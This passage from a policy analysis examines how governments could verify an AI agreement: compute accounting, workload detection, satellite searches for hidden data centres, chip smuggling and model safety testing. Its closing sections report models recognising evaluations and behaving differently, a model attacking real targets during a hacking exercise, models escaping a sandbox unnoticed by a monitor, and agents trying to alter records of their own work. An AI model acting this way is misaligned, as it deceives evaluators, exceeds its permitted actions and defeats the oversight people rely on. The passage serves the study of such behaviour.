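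### Re-running a sample of the work

A cryptographic proof could in principle show, without revealing the model, that a developer did the work it reported, but this still takes far too much computing at this scale. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, cite a system that needs up to 15 minutes of extra computing to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model produced a single token (a word or part of one).

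They propose repeating a random sample of the work instead. For a training run, their method goes roughly like this:

1. The developer divides the run into blocks. Each block covers a few of the model's layers over a few steps of training.
2. During training, the developer saves the numbers that enter and leave each block, and sends the inspector a hash of them, which fixes the numbers without revealing them.
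3. Once the inspector has all the hashes, the inspector picks some blocks at random.
4. A secure computer loads the saved numbers for each chosen block, checks them against the hashes and repeats the calculation.
5. The computer compares its results with the saved ones, allowing for small rounding differences between chips, and tells the inspector only whether they match.

Steps 2 and 3 must happen in that order, because a developer who knew in advance which blocks the inspector would pick could do those honestly and falsify the rest.

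If the inspector re-runs a fraction *f* of the blocks, each false block has a 1 − *f* chance of going unchecked, and the chance of catching at least one of *k* false blocks is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. If 300 blocks are false, an inspector who re-runs 1% of the work has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of catching at least one.

The result depends heavily on *k*. If the violation needed only ten false blocks, the same 1% sample would catch it about 10% of the time, and the inspector would have to re-run roughly a quarter of all the work to restore a 95% chance of detection. Sampling is therefore much more likely to expose a developer who disguises weeks of secret training than one who falsifies a few steps. Smaller blocks help, because the same violation then spreads over more of them.

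Jin and colleagues tried the method on two open models, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. Keeping the records slowed training by 11% to 36%, and each block took between 21 seconds and about two minutes to check. Storage may be a bigger obstacle, because the Qwen model produced at least 179 gigabytes of records for every 2,048 training examples, and a frontier model trains on far more examples.

The method also works less well for checking a model's answers to users. In a common low-precision number format, the rounding differences were so large that a dishonest company could hide changes inside them. A more precise format made the differences at least a thousand times smaller.

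Jin and colleagues designed this for customers who do not trust their cloud provider, and they assume that nobody can break into the secure computer. A government might be able to, so Baker and colleagues would use a trusted cluster. Baker and colleagues also warn that a developer might pass a partial re-run with records of work it never did, and they list the tests needed to detect this as an unsolved problem.

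Re-running the reported jobs, even perfectly, cannot reveal a job that the developer never reported. To detect one, the inspector has to know how much work the chips did in total.

### Adding up the computing

*Compute accounting* compares the work a data centre reported with the work its chips could have done or appear to have done. If the two match, the chips were not also running a secret job.

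A site with 10,000 H100-class chips running at 40% of their peak speed performs about 10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 2.6 × 10⁶ operations in 30 days, or 10²⁵ FLOP. If the inspector can measure this total only to within 5%, about 5 × 10²³ FLOP could go unaccounted for each month. Over two months that adds up to 10²⁴ FLOP, enough for a training run at the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. A developer could hide this much computation by reporting that its chips ran at 38% of peak speed when they ran at 40%.

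The same error matters much less under a higher limit. Hiding a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP within it would take about 16 years at this site, but only about 19 months at a site with 100,000 chips. Accounting therefore works better for a high limit than a low one, and it becomes less useful as data centres grow.

Whether 5% is realistic depends on how the inspector measures the total. Electricity is the obvious thing to measure, since every operation uses some. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts, so a 5% error is half a megawatt, or the draw of 500 chips. A decent meter can measure that, but converting electricity into operations is difficult.

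Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the energy used per operation on Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip. It ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules, mostly because some number formats need much more energy than others. The same amount of electricity can therefore power very different amounts of computation, which makes it difficult to estimate one from the other.

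An inspector with only a power meter and the number format of the reported work could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's full capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a faster format than the reported work. This is a cautious upper limit that no real cheat may be able to reach. But in a test, researchers hid work equal to 41% of capacity while drawing no more energy than an honest run could.

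The uncertainty falls to 34% if the inspector can re-run the reported work, measure its energy use and learn the chip's clock speed, but no available method reliably reveals the clock speed. Assuming also that the hidden work resembles the real AI calculations tested lowers the uncertainty to about 7%, and assuming that the chip was already warmed up and busy lowers it to 5.9%.

Even 5.9% of capacity is worse than the 5% in the example, because the example's chips work at 40% of capacity, so 5% of their work is only 2% of capacity. If the A100 figures applied to the 10,000 H100s, the best case would leave room for about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations a month, and a secret run of 10²⁴ could be finished in 20 days. At the 41% that Kimpson and colleagues achieved in practice, it could be finished in three. The 41% figure probably exaggerates the danger, because the hidden work used 8-bit integers, which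 they do not consider a workable way to train a frontier model from scratch. They also tested single chips and give no figure for a whole data centre.

So a power meter alone cannot support the accounting that a low compute cap needs. It can support a much cruder check, because chips cannot train a model without drawing power.

### What the experiments of 2026 found

An inspector could also try to identify the kind of work a chip is doing. This matters for any agreement that restricts training but lets companies keep running their existing models.

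Training a model involves producing an answer and then working out how to adjust the weights, and the second step takes about twice as much computing as the first. Training therefore uses roughly three times as much energy as running the model on the same amount of text, and this difference is hard to hide. Three research teams tried to detect it on real hardware in 2026.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that every recent Nvidia chip already provides, such as temperature, power draw and memory use. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around a chip's power cable and recorded the current. Both teams trained a classifier on labelled examples of AI training and other work.

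Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, also measured current, but trained a detector only on the declared work and had it flag anything else. The inspector therefore does not have to guess how a cheat might disguise training.

| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hardware** | Nine Nvidia models, from a laptop chip to the B200 | One H200 | One H200 |
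| **Data** | 1,404 runs, about 117 chip-hours | 1,610 recordings of five seconds each | 23.4 hours of recordings |
| **Overall accuracy** | 98.2% | 97% on AI models new to the detector | Does not sort work into types |
| **Detection of disguised training** | 95% on average for unfamiliar disguises; 43–87% for the hardest | At least 99% for three unfamiliar disguises; 48–88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an added rule | At least 99.9% of five-second windows; all 188 hidden episodes in a day-long test |
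| **False alarms** | 3.06% of other work | None from the added rule on the recordings that set it | One in 8.8 hours of declared work |

These results are good for a field that had hardly any measurements two years earlier, but they also show that deliberate concealment lowers the detection rate, sometimes to about 50%. In both classifier studies, the detector did much better once it had trained on examples of a disguise. Rahman and Tajdari repeated this process for five rounds, and after each round the detector caught every disguise it had trained on. They conclude that the structure of the contest favours the defender. That may be right for cloud customers, whose tricks a provider will eventually see, but a government with one secret project would try hard never to reveal an example that a detector could be trained on.

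The four disguises in Gargiulo and Kulp's study slowed training by 28% to 69%. A cheater who loses half their training speed needs twice as many chips or twice as long, and either makes it more likely that the other five layers will detect the cheating.

Kimpson's figure of one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 1,100 false alarms an hour across 10,000 chips. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when hundreds of connected chips raise one together, since a large training run needs many chips at once. This would filter out random errors but not systematic ones, because an unusual but innocent job that triggers the detector on one chip will probably do so on every chip that runs it. The figure is also uncertain, as the tested chip was idle for most of the 8.8 hours. It answered queries for only about half an hour, and though it raised no alarms in that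 time, the period is too short to rule out a true rate of six an hour while answering queries.

An alarm from Kimpson's detector also means only that the chip did something undeclared. The alarm sounded almost continuously during harmless but undeclared scientific-style computing. Operators would therefore have to declare everything they run, which might be impossible for a cloud company with thousands of customers. Baker and colleagues suggest a graduated response to ambiguous evidence, in which inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate, and only later demand that the operator pause the cluster.

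More seriously, each method relies on something the operator might corrupt. Rahman and Tajdari's readings come from software that the operator controls, so the operator could forge them. Their accuracy figures hold only if somebody builds chips that protect the readings. Kimpson's detector avoids this problem by using an external probe, but it has to learn from recordings of honest work on the operator's own chips. When Kimpson mixed some training into those recordings, the detector missed hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would have to control the recording sessions, then test the detector by running training themselves.

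Nobody has yet tried these methods at the scale of a frontier data centre. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at a time, although they found training across several chips easier to detect than training on one. Kimpson's test model had 168 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model. Whole sites have been studied only in simulation. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for training in the power draw of an entire data centre, but a mathematical model generated all of its data.

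The network tap is at an earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It would hash all the traffic and send the inspector only the hashes. The inspector could later pick hashes at random and require the operator to produce the original data, inside a trusted cluster, and show that it came from reported work. By the same arithmetic as before, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching an operator who had misreported one record in a thousand, however large the data centre.

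The design is attractive mainly because neither country has to trust a processor made by the other. Simple optical splitters send a copy of the light in each fibre to both sides, so each can confirm what the other's equipment is doing. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the device needs, so neither can use those numbers to smuggle out a message. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration from cheap parts in a few months.

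The designers have not tested the design in hardware, so there is no detection rate to report. It is meant to stop an operator from getting the results of a secret job out of the data centre, not to stop the job from running. In the designers' worst-case estimate, a site with 200,000 chips could still leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days. They expect that leak to shrink if developers make their models' calculations exactly repeatable, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek has begun to do. The design also assumes that guards have found every other cable and radio in the building.

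### What is ready and what is not

If Washington and Beijing wanted to check each other's declared data centres next month, they could use:

- **Inspectors.** They could visit declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that nobody moves them. Scher and Thiergart think governments could begin this immediately.
- **People who work there.** Governments could set up confidential reporting channels and interview staff.
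- **National intelligence.** Both countries already collect it and need no agreement to do so.
- **Switched-off machines.** An inspector can confirm that a cluster has no power far more easily than what a running one is computing. This would suit a short pause, but the owner loses the use of the chips.
- **Cloud companies' own monitoring.** A provider can trust readings from its own chips, so it could use a detector like Rahman and Tajdari's on its customers now. A rival government would still have to take the provider's word for the results.

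They could not yet rely on:

- **Trusted clusters** for re-running work and testing models, which both countries would have to secure.
- **Chips with protected readings**, so that operators cannot forge what the chips report.
- **Network taps** that engineers have built and that hostile experts have tried to defeat.
- **Sensors for whole data centres**, in tamper-proof cases, with known error rates on thousands of chips.
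- **Software for matching reports to measurements**, including tests for faked training records and good predictions of how much power a reported job should use.

Limits on the connections between chips fall somewhere between the lists. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of perhaps 128 chips with fast links within each group and very slow links to everything else. The slow links could carry text to and from users but not the much larger amounts of data needed to train across many groups. Inspectors would need to examine the cables, without having to see any code. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only minor changes to existing technology, which makes it one of the most promising options for an agreement that bans large training runs but lets companies keep serving customers.

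Most of the second list depends more on money and effort than on new science. Scher and Thiergart said in November 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed first needed years of research. They thought engineers could design and test one version of a secure monitoring device, suitable for existing chips, in under two years. Cankaya and colleagues' untested design is the closest to such a device among the 2026 studies.

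### Access in place of technology

Scher and Thiergart argue that governments need not wait for technology that does not exist yet, because physical access can often substitute for it. For example, an inspector who can clamp a probe on a power cable does not need a chip that protects its own readings. An inspector who can briefly see the operator's code can label recordings correctly instead of inferring what the chips were doing. They conclude that many agreements would probably be verifiable even at short notice, given enough political will.

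Probing a random sample of chips works fairly well when a secret job uses a moderate number of them. If the job uses 1,000 of a site's 10,000 chips and inspectors attach probes to 50 chips at random, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one probed chip belongs to the job. But the operator would see the probes and could keep the job away from those chips, so inspectors would have to live at or near the site and move the probes often and without warning.

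Letting inspectors into a data centre also reveals more of the host's secrets than monitoring it with technology would. A sealed meter reveals a few numbers, while a person in the building sees the layout, the equipment and perhaps the code. Host governments have long managed this risk in nuclear arms control by escorting inspectors everywhere. The United States and the Soviet Union also told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, which Baker and colleagues cite to show that states can tolerate sharing the locations of data centres. This is weaker evidence that states can tolerate sharing what happens inside them, because a list of missile bases does not help a rival build a better missile, whereas a look at a developer's training code might help it build a better model.

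Scher and Thiergart say little about whether states would admit inspectors, beyond calling it politically difficult. The obstacles are greater without a treaty. Private companies own most American data centres, and a President who has made only a political commitment may have no legal power to make them admit Chinese officials. The inspectors would probably still need binding immunity. The best non-binding precedent, the Stockholm Document, covered only military exercises, where there was much less to steal.

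Governments might still accept less intrusive access on that basis. A visit to count chips, a meter outside the building or a seal on a switched-off cluster reveals little of commercial value, and the host could end the arrangement whenever it liked. The other side would know at once if it did, but might not detect secret training as quickly. Without binding rules on secrecy, governments are much less likely to accept probes beside running chips, interviews with researchers or any inspection of code.

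Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes, including voluntary ones with companies. Two countries could each open one older data centre, running models that are no longer secret, and let the other's engineers try to detect training that the host had hidden there as a test. The engineers would get their first error rates from a full-size site, and neither country would have to show the other its best model.

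## Can hidden chips and data centres be found?

The checks on declared data centres work only if inspectors know where all the chips are. A government with 50,000 H100s in an unreported building could pass every check and still complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide policing a compute limit into three problems: keeping chips at monitored sites within the rules, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. They conclude that as the limit falls, finding undeclared chips becomes intractable first.

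Unlike the other two problems, hidden data centres leave governments with no last resort. Inspectors can have a suspect chip switched off, and governments that lose track of new chips can halt production at the few factories that make them, but nobody can switch off a data centre they have not found. Smaller sites are harder to find because they look more like ordinary buildings, and there are far more ordinary buildings of that size to rule out.

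Tracking new chips would make the search much easier. If it worked perfectly, governments would only have to look for chips that were already hidden when the agreement began. The longer the agreement is delayed, the more hidden chips there will be to find. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

### Counting the chips

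Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. It had located sites holding about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, which would be a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster.

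These counts are less exact than they look. Epoch AI usually counts in *H100-equivalents*, the number of H100s that would have the same computing power, and the 20.2 million figure appears to use this unit. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), the group found in April 2026 that it had counted about 1 million H100-equivalents twice. That is as many as Koopmanschap and Barten expect to be missing in total.

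The 15% figure is also out of date. It comes from November 2025, when the group covered 13 large American sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the share at 46% for 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The share roughly tripled in a year, even though the world's stock of chips was growing quickly.

This is encouraging, but most of these companies openly announced their sites, and American local governments often put the building permits online. Only three of the 86 sites in an earlier version of the data were in China, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of open sources. Even when Epoch AI has found a site, the owner may be uncertain. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* lists the estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents at a data centre in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, as "possibly" ByteDance's.

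Estimates of China's total compute are rougher still. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares an estimate of about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, from adding up the supply of chips, with one of about 2.8 million, based on the work Chinese companies need chips for. The second estimate involved a lot of guesswork, so the close match is limited evidence that either is accurate. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the verified figures for China as a lower bound.

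China would have to check a much larger stock of chips than the United States would. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs data that about 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Undercounting the American stock by 1% would therefore miss about as much computing power as undercounting the Chinese stock by 7%.

### What satellites can find

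An AI data centre gives off a lot of heat, so it usually has large cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building. Analysts look for this equipment, along with rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They can also use the cooling equipment to estimate a site's power. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, measured their fans and estimated 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit.

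The same approach works in China when the site is large. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes how analysts tracked Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, from when the land was cleared in October 2023. They judged that a building was running when images showed its fans blurred by movement. By August 2026, they estimated that the campus held 81,000 H100-equivalents and could supply them with 170 MW of power.

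Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres down to about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-class chips. A data centre of that size has cooling towers that look out of place on such a small building. A site with a tenth of the chips can use the same sort of chillers as a hospital or supermarket.

The evidence for this limit is thin. It comes from one test of a classifier by Joshua Clymer, which found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed four, all between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but some larger ones may go unnoticed, since Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious cooling equipment outside. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, partly because smaller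 ones may occupy existing buildings.

The 10 MW limit also assumes that nobody is trying to hide a data centre. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

### Why the threshold matters so much

Ten thousand H100s working at 40% of their peak speed perform 4 × 10¹⁸ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. They would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days and 10²⁶ in about 290 days. The table repeats the calculation for other sizes.

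| H100-class chips | Power | Appearance from above | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **100,000** | 100 MW | Large site with rows of cooling equipment | 7 hours | 29 days |
| **10,000** | 10 MW | Small building with unusually large cooling towers | 3 days | 290 days |
| **1,000** | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 8 years |
| **100** | 0.1 MW | 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 290 days | 79 years |

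A government that wanted to break a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to build a site that satellites can probably detect, or keep a smaller one secret for most of a year or longer. It could break a limit of 10²⁴, the one in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, in a month with 1,000 chips in an inconspicuous building. Outsiders can therefore police a high limit but not a low one. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that specify a ban in FLOP. Two of the proposals set it at 10²⁷, which 10,000 chips would take about eight years to reach.

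The table overstates the margin at 10²⁶ because the calculation uses the H100's speed with 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI believes most frontier developers now train with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast. That cuts 290 days to about 146.

A government could also split a training run between sites. Ten sites with 5,000 chips each would each fall below the satellite limit, and together they could reach 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days if the links between them didn't slow training. In practice the links would slow it somewhat, but developers are getting better at training across sites. This possibility is one reason Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret buildings.

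Better chips also weaken satellite detection, because satellites can detect a site's heat but not its computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 1.02 million H100-equivalents on 824 MW, or about 12,400 per 10 MW. Nvidia claims that its new Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation. With that much improvement over Abilene, a 10 MW site would support about 67,000 H100-equivalents, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in six weeks.

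Huawei's chips have the opposite effect. At Horinger, 10 MW supports only about 4,800 H100-equivalents, which would need about 20 months. A secret Chinese project would do better with smuggled Nvidia chips.

### Chips that leave the records

Smuggling is the best available evidence of how many chips can evade a government that is trying to track them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is enough to fill 66 sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents each.

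Epoch AI's estimate of chip smuggling into China combines two methods. The first starts with the chips reported in indictments and the press as diverted from legitimate supply chains, and gives a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by how much each one sells, and gives about 700,000. The main uncertainty in the first method is the share of smuggling that becomes public, which Epoch AI puts between 10% and 80%.

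Some of the evidence came from comparing records that ought to agree. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may not have gone to China.

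Tracking individual shipments reveals far less. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and mainland China over three years, worth about $13.4 million in total. The gap in the Malaysian figures is more than 200 times as large.

The Chinese government may know about smuggled chips that are hidden from the US government, and it could include them in a declaration. If it left them out, American sales records would not reveal the omission.

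China's own chips could also supply a secret project. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal in computing power to 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output, but if Huawei sent 5% of those chips to an undeclared site, they could in theory reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 66 days. Huawei's weaker software would probably make it take longer.

For now, outsiders can estimate Huawei's production partly from its supplies of high-bandwidth memory, because much of that memory still comes from foreign stockpiles and smuggling. If Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. But as Chinese memory makers expand, outsiders will learn less from foreign suppliers' records about how many chips Huawei can build. Koopmanschap and Barten think frontier chip plants are too large and complex to build secretly, and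 expect this to remain true in the coming years.

### How cheaper training changes the search

Suppose two governments ban the kind of model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. If the compute needed keeps falling by a factor of three each year, the same model would take 10²⁵ FLOP after about two years, and a site with 1,000 chips could train it in 290 days. After a little more than four years, it would take 10²⁴ FLOP, and the same site could train it in a month.

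The governments could keep the limit at 10²⁶ and still police it from outside, but the models it allowed would become more dangerous every year. They could instead lower the limit to keep up, but within a few years it would be too low for satellites to help enforce.

### What a state can do alone

A government can begin much of this search without asking its rival for anything. Other methods need the rival's permission or its records.

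| Method | Can a state use it alone? | How a cheat could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| **Satellite images** | Yes | Use smaller sites, existing buildings or underground halls |
| **Published trade figures, permits and company statements** | Yes, if the rival publishes them | Stop publishing |
| **Chip sales records** | Only for chips that its own or its allies' companies make | Smuggle chips or buy through shell companies |
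| **Spies and intercepted communications** | Yes | Keep the team small and the computers offline |
| **Aircraft and drones** | Only by entering the rival's airspace covertly | Refuse permission to fly |
| **Electricity records** | No, it needs the utility's help | Generate power on site |
| **Vibration and noise sensors** | Only by placing them covertly near a suspected site | Dampen the vibrations |
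| **Protected whistleblowers and staff interviews** | No, the rival has to allow them | Choose loyal staff |

Electricity records become less useful for finding data centres as the centres get smaller. A 2023 estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of data centres above 10 MW worldwide at between 335 and 1,325, few enough that inspectors could plausibly visit all of those in one country. The same estimate put the number above 0.1 MW at 10,000 to 30,000, and millions of ordinary American businesses use about that much power.

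An exporting country could also require its companies to build location checks into new chips. A chip would answer signals from servers in known places, and the delay in its replies would show roughly where it was. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location. The requirement would not cover chips that China makes or the millions of chips already sold.

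The methods work better together than any one does alone. Even if outsiders could count China's 2.7 million H100-equivalents to within 10%, China could still hide 270,000, enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 11 days. But it would have to spread them over at least 27 sites to keep each one too small for satellites to detect. Each site would need staff, power and fast links to the others, and one informant might expose the whole network.

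If the compute limit were high, two governments could start with a political commitment and use their own satellites, spies and trade data to check compliance, without admitting inspectors. A low limit would require much more from China, including production records from Huawei and its suppliers. Those records would also help the United States find gaps in its export controls, so China has a strong reason to withhold them.

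## Can the safety of a model be checked?

Even a perfect count of a country's chips would not show whether its models are dangerous. An inspector who measured only compute could not distinguish between two developers who each used 10²⁶ FLOP for training, one after filtering material on dangerous viruses from its data and the other after seeking more of it.

A government needs evaluations to judge the model itself, and how much these can prove depends on what the other government claims. Suppose Beijing tells Washington that a Chinese developer tested a new model's hacking skills, that the model completed 4 of 100 tasks, that the developer now sells this same model, and that the model is safe. The evidence for each of these four claims is weaker than for the one before.

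| Claim | What would confirm it | What would still be unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer ran the test** | Secure records, a witness, or a re-run of part of the work | Whether it was a good test |
| **The model got this score** | Repeating a sample of the tasks on the same model | Whether the model could have done better |
| **The tested model is the one in use** | Matching the tested weights and safeguards to those on the developer's servers | What the developer runs in-house, and what it changes tomorrow |
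| **The model is safe** | Nothing conclusive, though many tests and a long record of use would help | How the model behaves in situations nobody has tested |

### From a test to a safe model

Inspectors can confirm that a test took place by using the methods that show which computation a chip ran. They can also repeat some tests cheaply. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network for measuring how well AI can hack. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Twelve attempts at that price cost about $2,000, which would rent 10,000 chips for six minutes at $2 per chip per hour. Counting compute could not show whether a developer had run the test, because it uses too little to stand out.

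Repeating the tasks would also expose a false score. But an honestly reported score can still mislead, because it shows only what the model did on that occasion. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, and it warned that even the new results showed only the minimum the models could do. A high score therefore proves that a model can do something dangerous, while a low score may mean only that the testers failed to bring out its full capabilities. This is a problem for an agreement because governments would most want to verify low scores.

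The tested model and the one in use can differ for innocent reasons. The blogger thezvi points out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic gave the independent evaluator METR an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2, which was stronger at AI research than the version it released. The OpenAI models that AISI tested lacked the public versions' guardrails against cyberattacks. In both cases the testers saw the more dangerous version, as they should in a safety test. An agreement would have to rule out testing a safer version than the one in use.

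A hash of the weights would reveal a swapped model but not a change in the safeguards around it. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and Mythos has looser safeguards, mainly for biology and cybersecurity. If the weights are identical, the hashes will match even though Mythos will answer some requests that Fable refuses. An inspector would need to check the whole product and repeat the check after each update.

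Checks on products still miss the models that developers keep in-house. According to the business site Inc. Russia, AISI's leaders wrote to the British prime minister on 30 November that companies increasingly use their strongest models in-house for months before release and may never release some of them.

The claim that a model is safe is much harder to support. In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking exercise 43 times on Anthropic's Mythos 5, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Testers will easily notice a failure that occurs in a fifth of runs. If it occurred once in 1,000 runs, 43 runs would have only about a 4% chance of revealing it, and testers would need about 3,000 runs for a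 95% chance. At the same failure rate, a model that people use a million times a day would fail about 1,000 times a day.

The two governments would also have to agree on what "safe" means. According to the Korean news site OhmyNews, American debate concentrates on how powerful a model is, while China's official list of AI risks is much broader. The list includes threats to ideological security and counts supply disruptions caused by other countries' export controls as a safety risk inherent in AI. Washington will not accept that its own export controls are a safety risk, so a shared test would have to be limited to dangers both governments recognize, such as help with biological weapons.

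### Models that recognise a test

All of this assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. The ability to recognise a test, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, is now very common among models. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

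The 96% figure measures only how often the possibility came up. Anthropic has tried to get closer to measuring how often it changed what the model did. Its investigators examined the model's internal activity during automated audits, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. They found this in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody outside the company can tell how far to discount a good result.

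The discount could be large. As an invented example, suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival's model has a serious flaw, and the test catches 80% of flawed models. If the model passes, the chance of a flaw drops to about 5%. But if models that recognise the test behave better during it, so that it catches only 20% of flawed ones, a pass lowers the chance only to about 17%. The government then learns very little from the pass, even though the developer ran the same test and reported the result honestly.

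A test in which a model behaves badly is still informative. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed AISI's July incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated people, and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

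Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the replays, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Both are expert teams, and Anthropic built the models, so a Chinese inspector with less access could hardly expect to settle the question.

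### What monitoring can add

If tests before release cannot show whether a model is safe, its developer can keep monitoring it afterwards. Developers now commonly use a second AI model to monitor the first by reading its actions, its written reasoning, or both. For a rival government, the advantage of a promise to monitor is that it covers how people actually use the model.

This method is also getting weaker, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). The AISI researchers found that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than they had expected. One such property is that a model has to write out its reasoning to solve a hard problem. ifeng reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The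 previous best among the models AISI had tested was on problems that would take about six minutes.

AISI also told models to try to leave a simulated *sandbox*, a closed environment that limits a program's access, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complicated steps. AISI tested an early version with its safeguards off, so the results do not describe the public product.

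Developers' reports support this. Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors, and OpenAI reported a marked decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI added that its agents had tried to alter records of their own work. The agents' reasoning remained readable in those cases, and METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with it. The companies deserve credit for publishing findings that make their products look worse. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

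AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. It sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. An agreement that relied on monitors would therefore need regular tests of the monitors too.

### Who may look inside

The quality of all this evidence depends on who collects it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has admitted that even when the company publishes hundreds of pages on a model, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (highlighted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). An outsider who chooses what to examine can provide better evidence.

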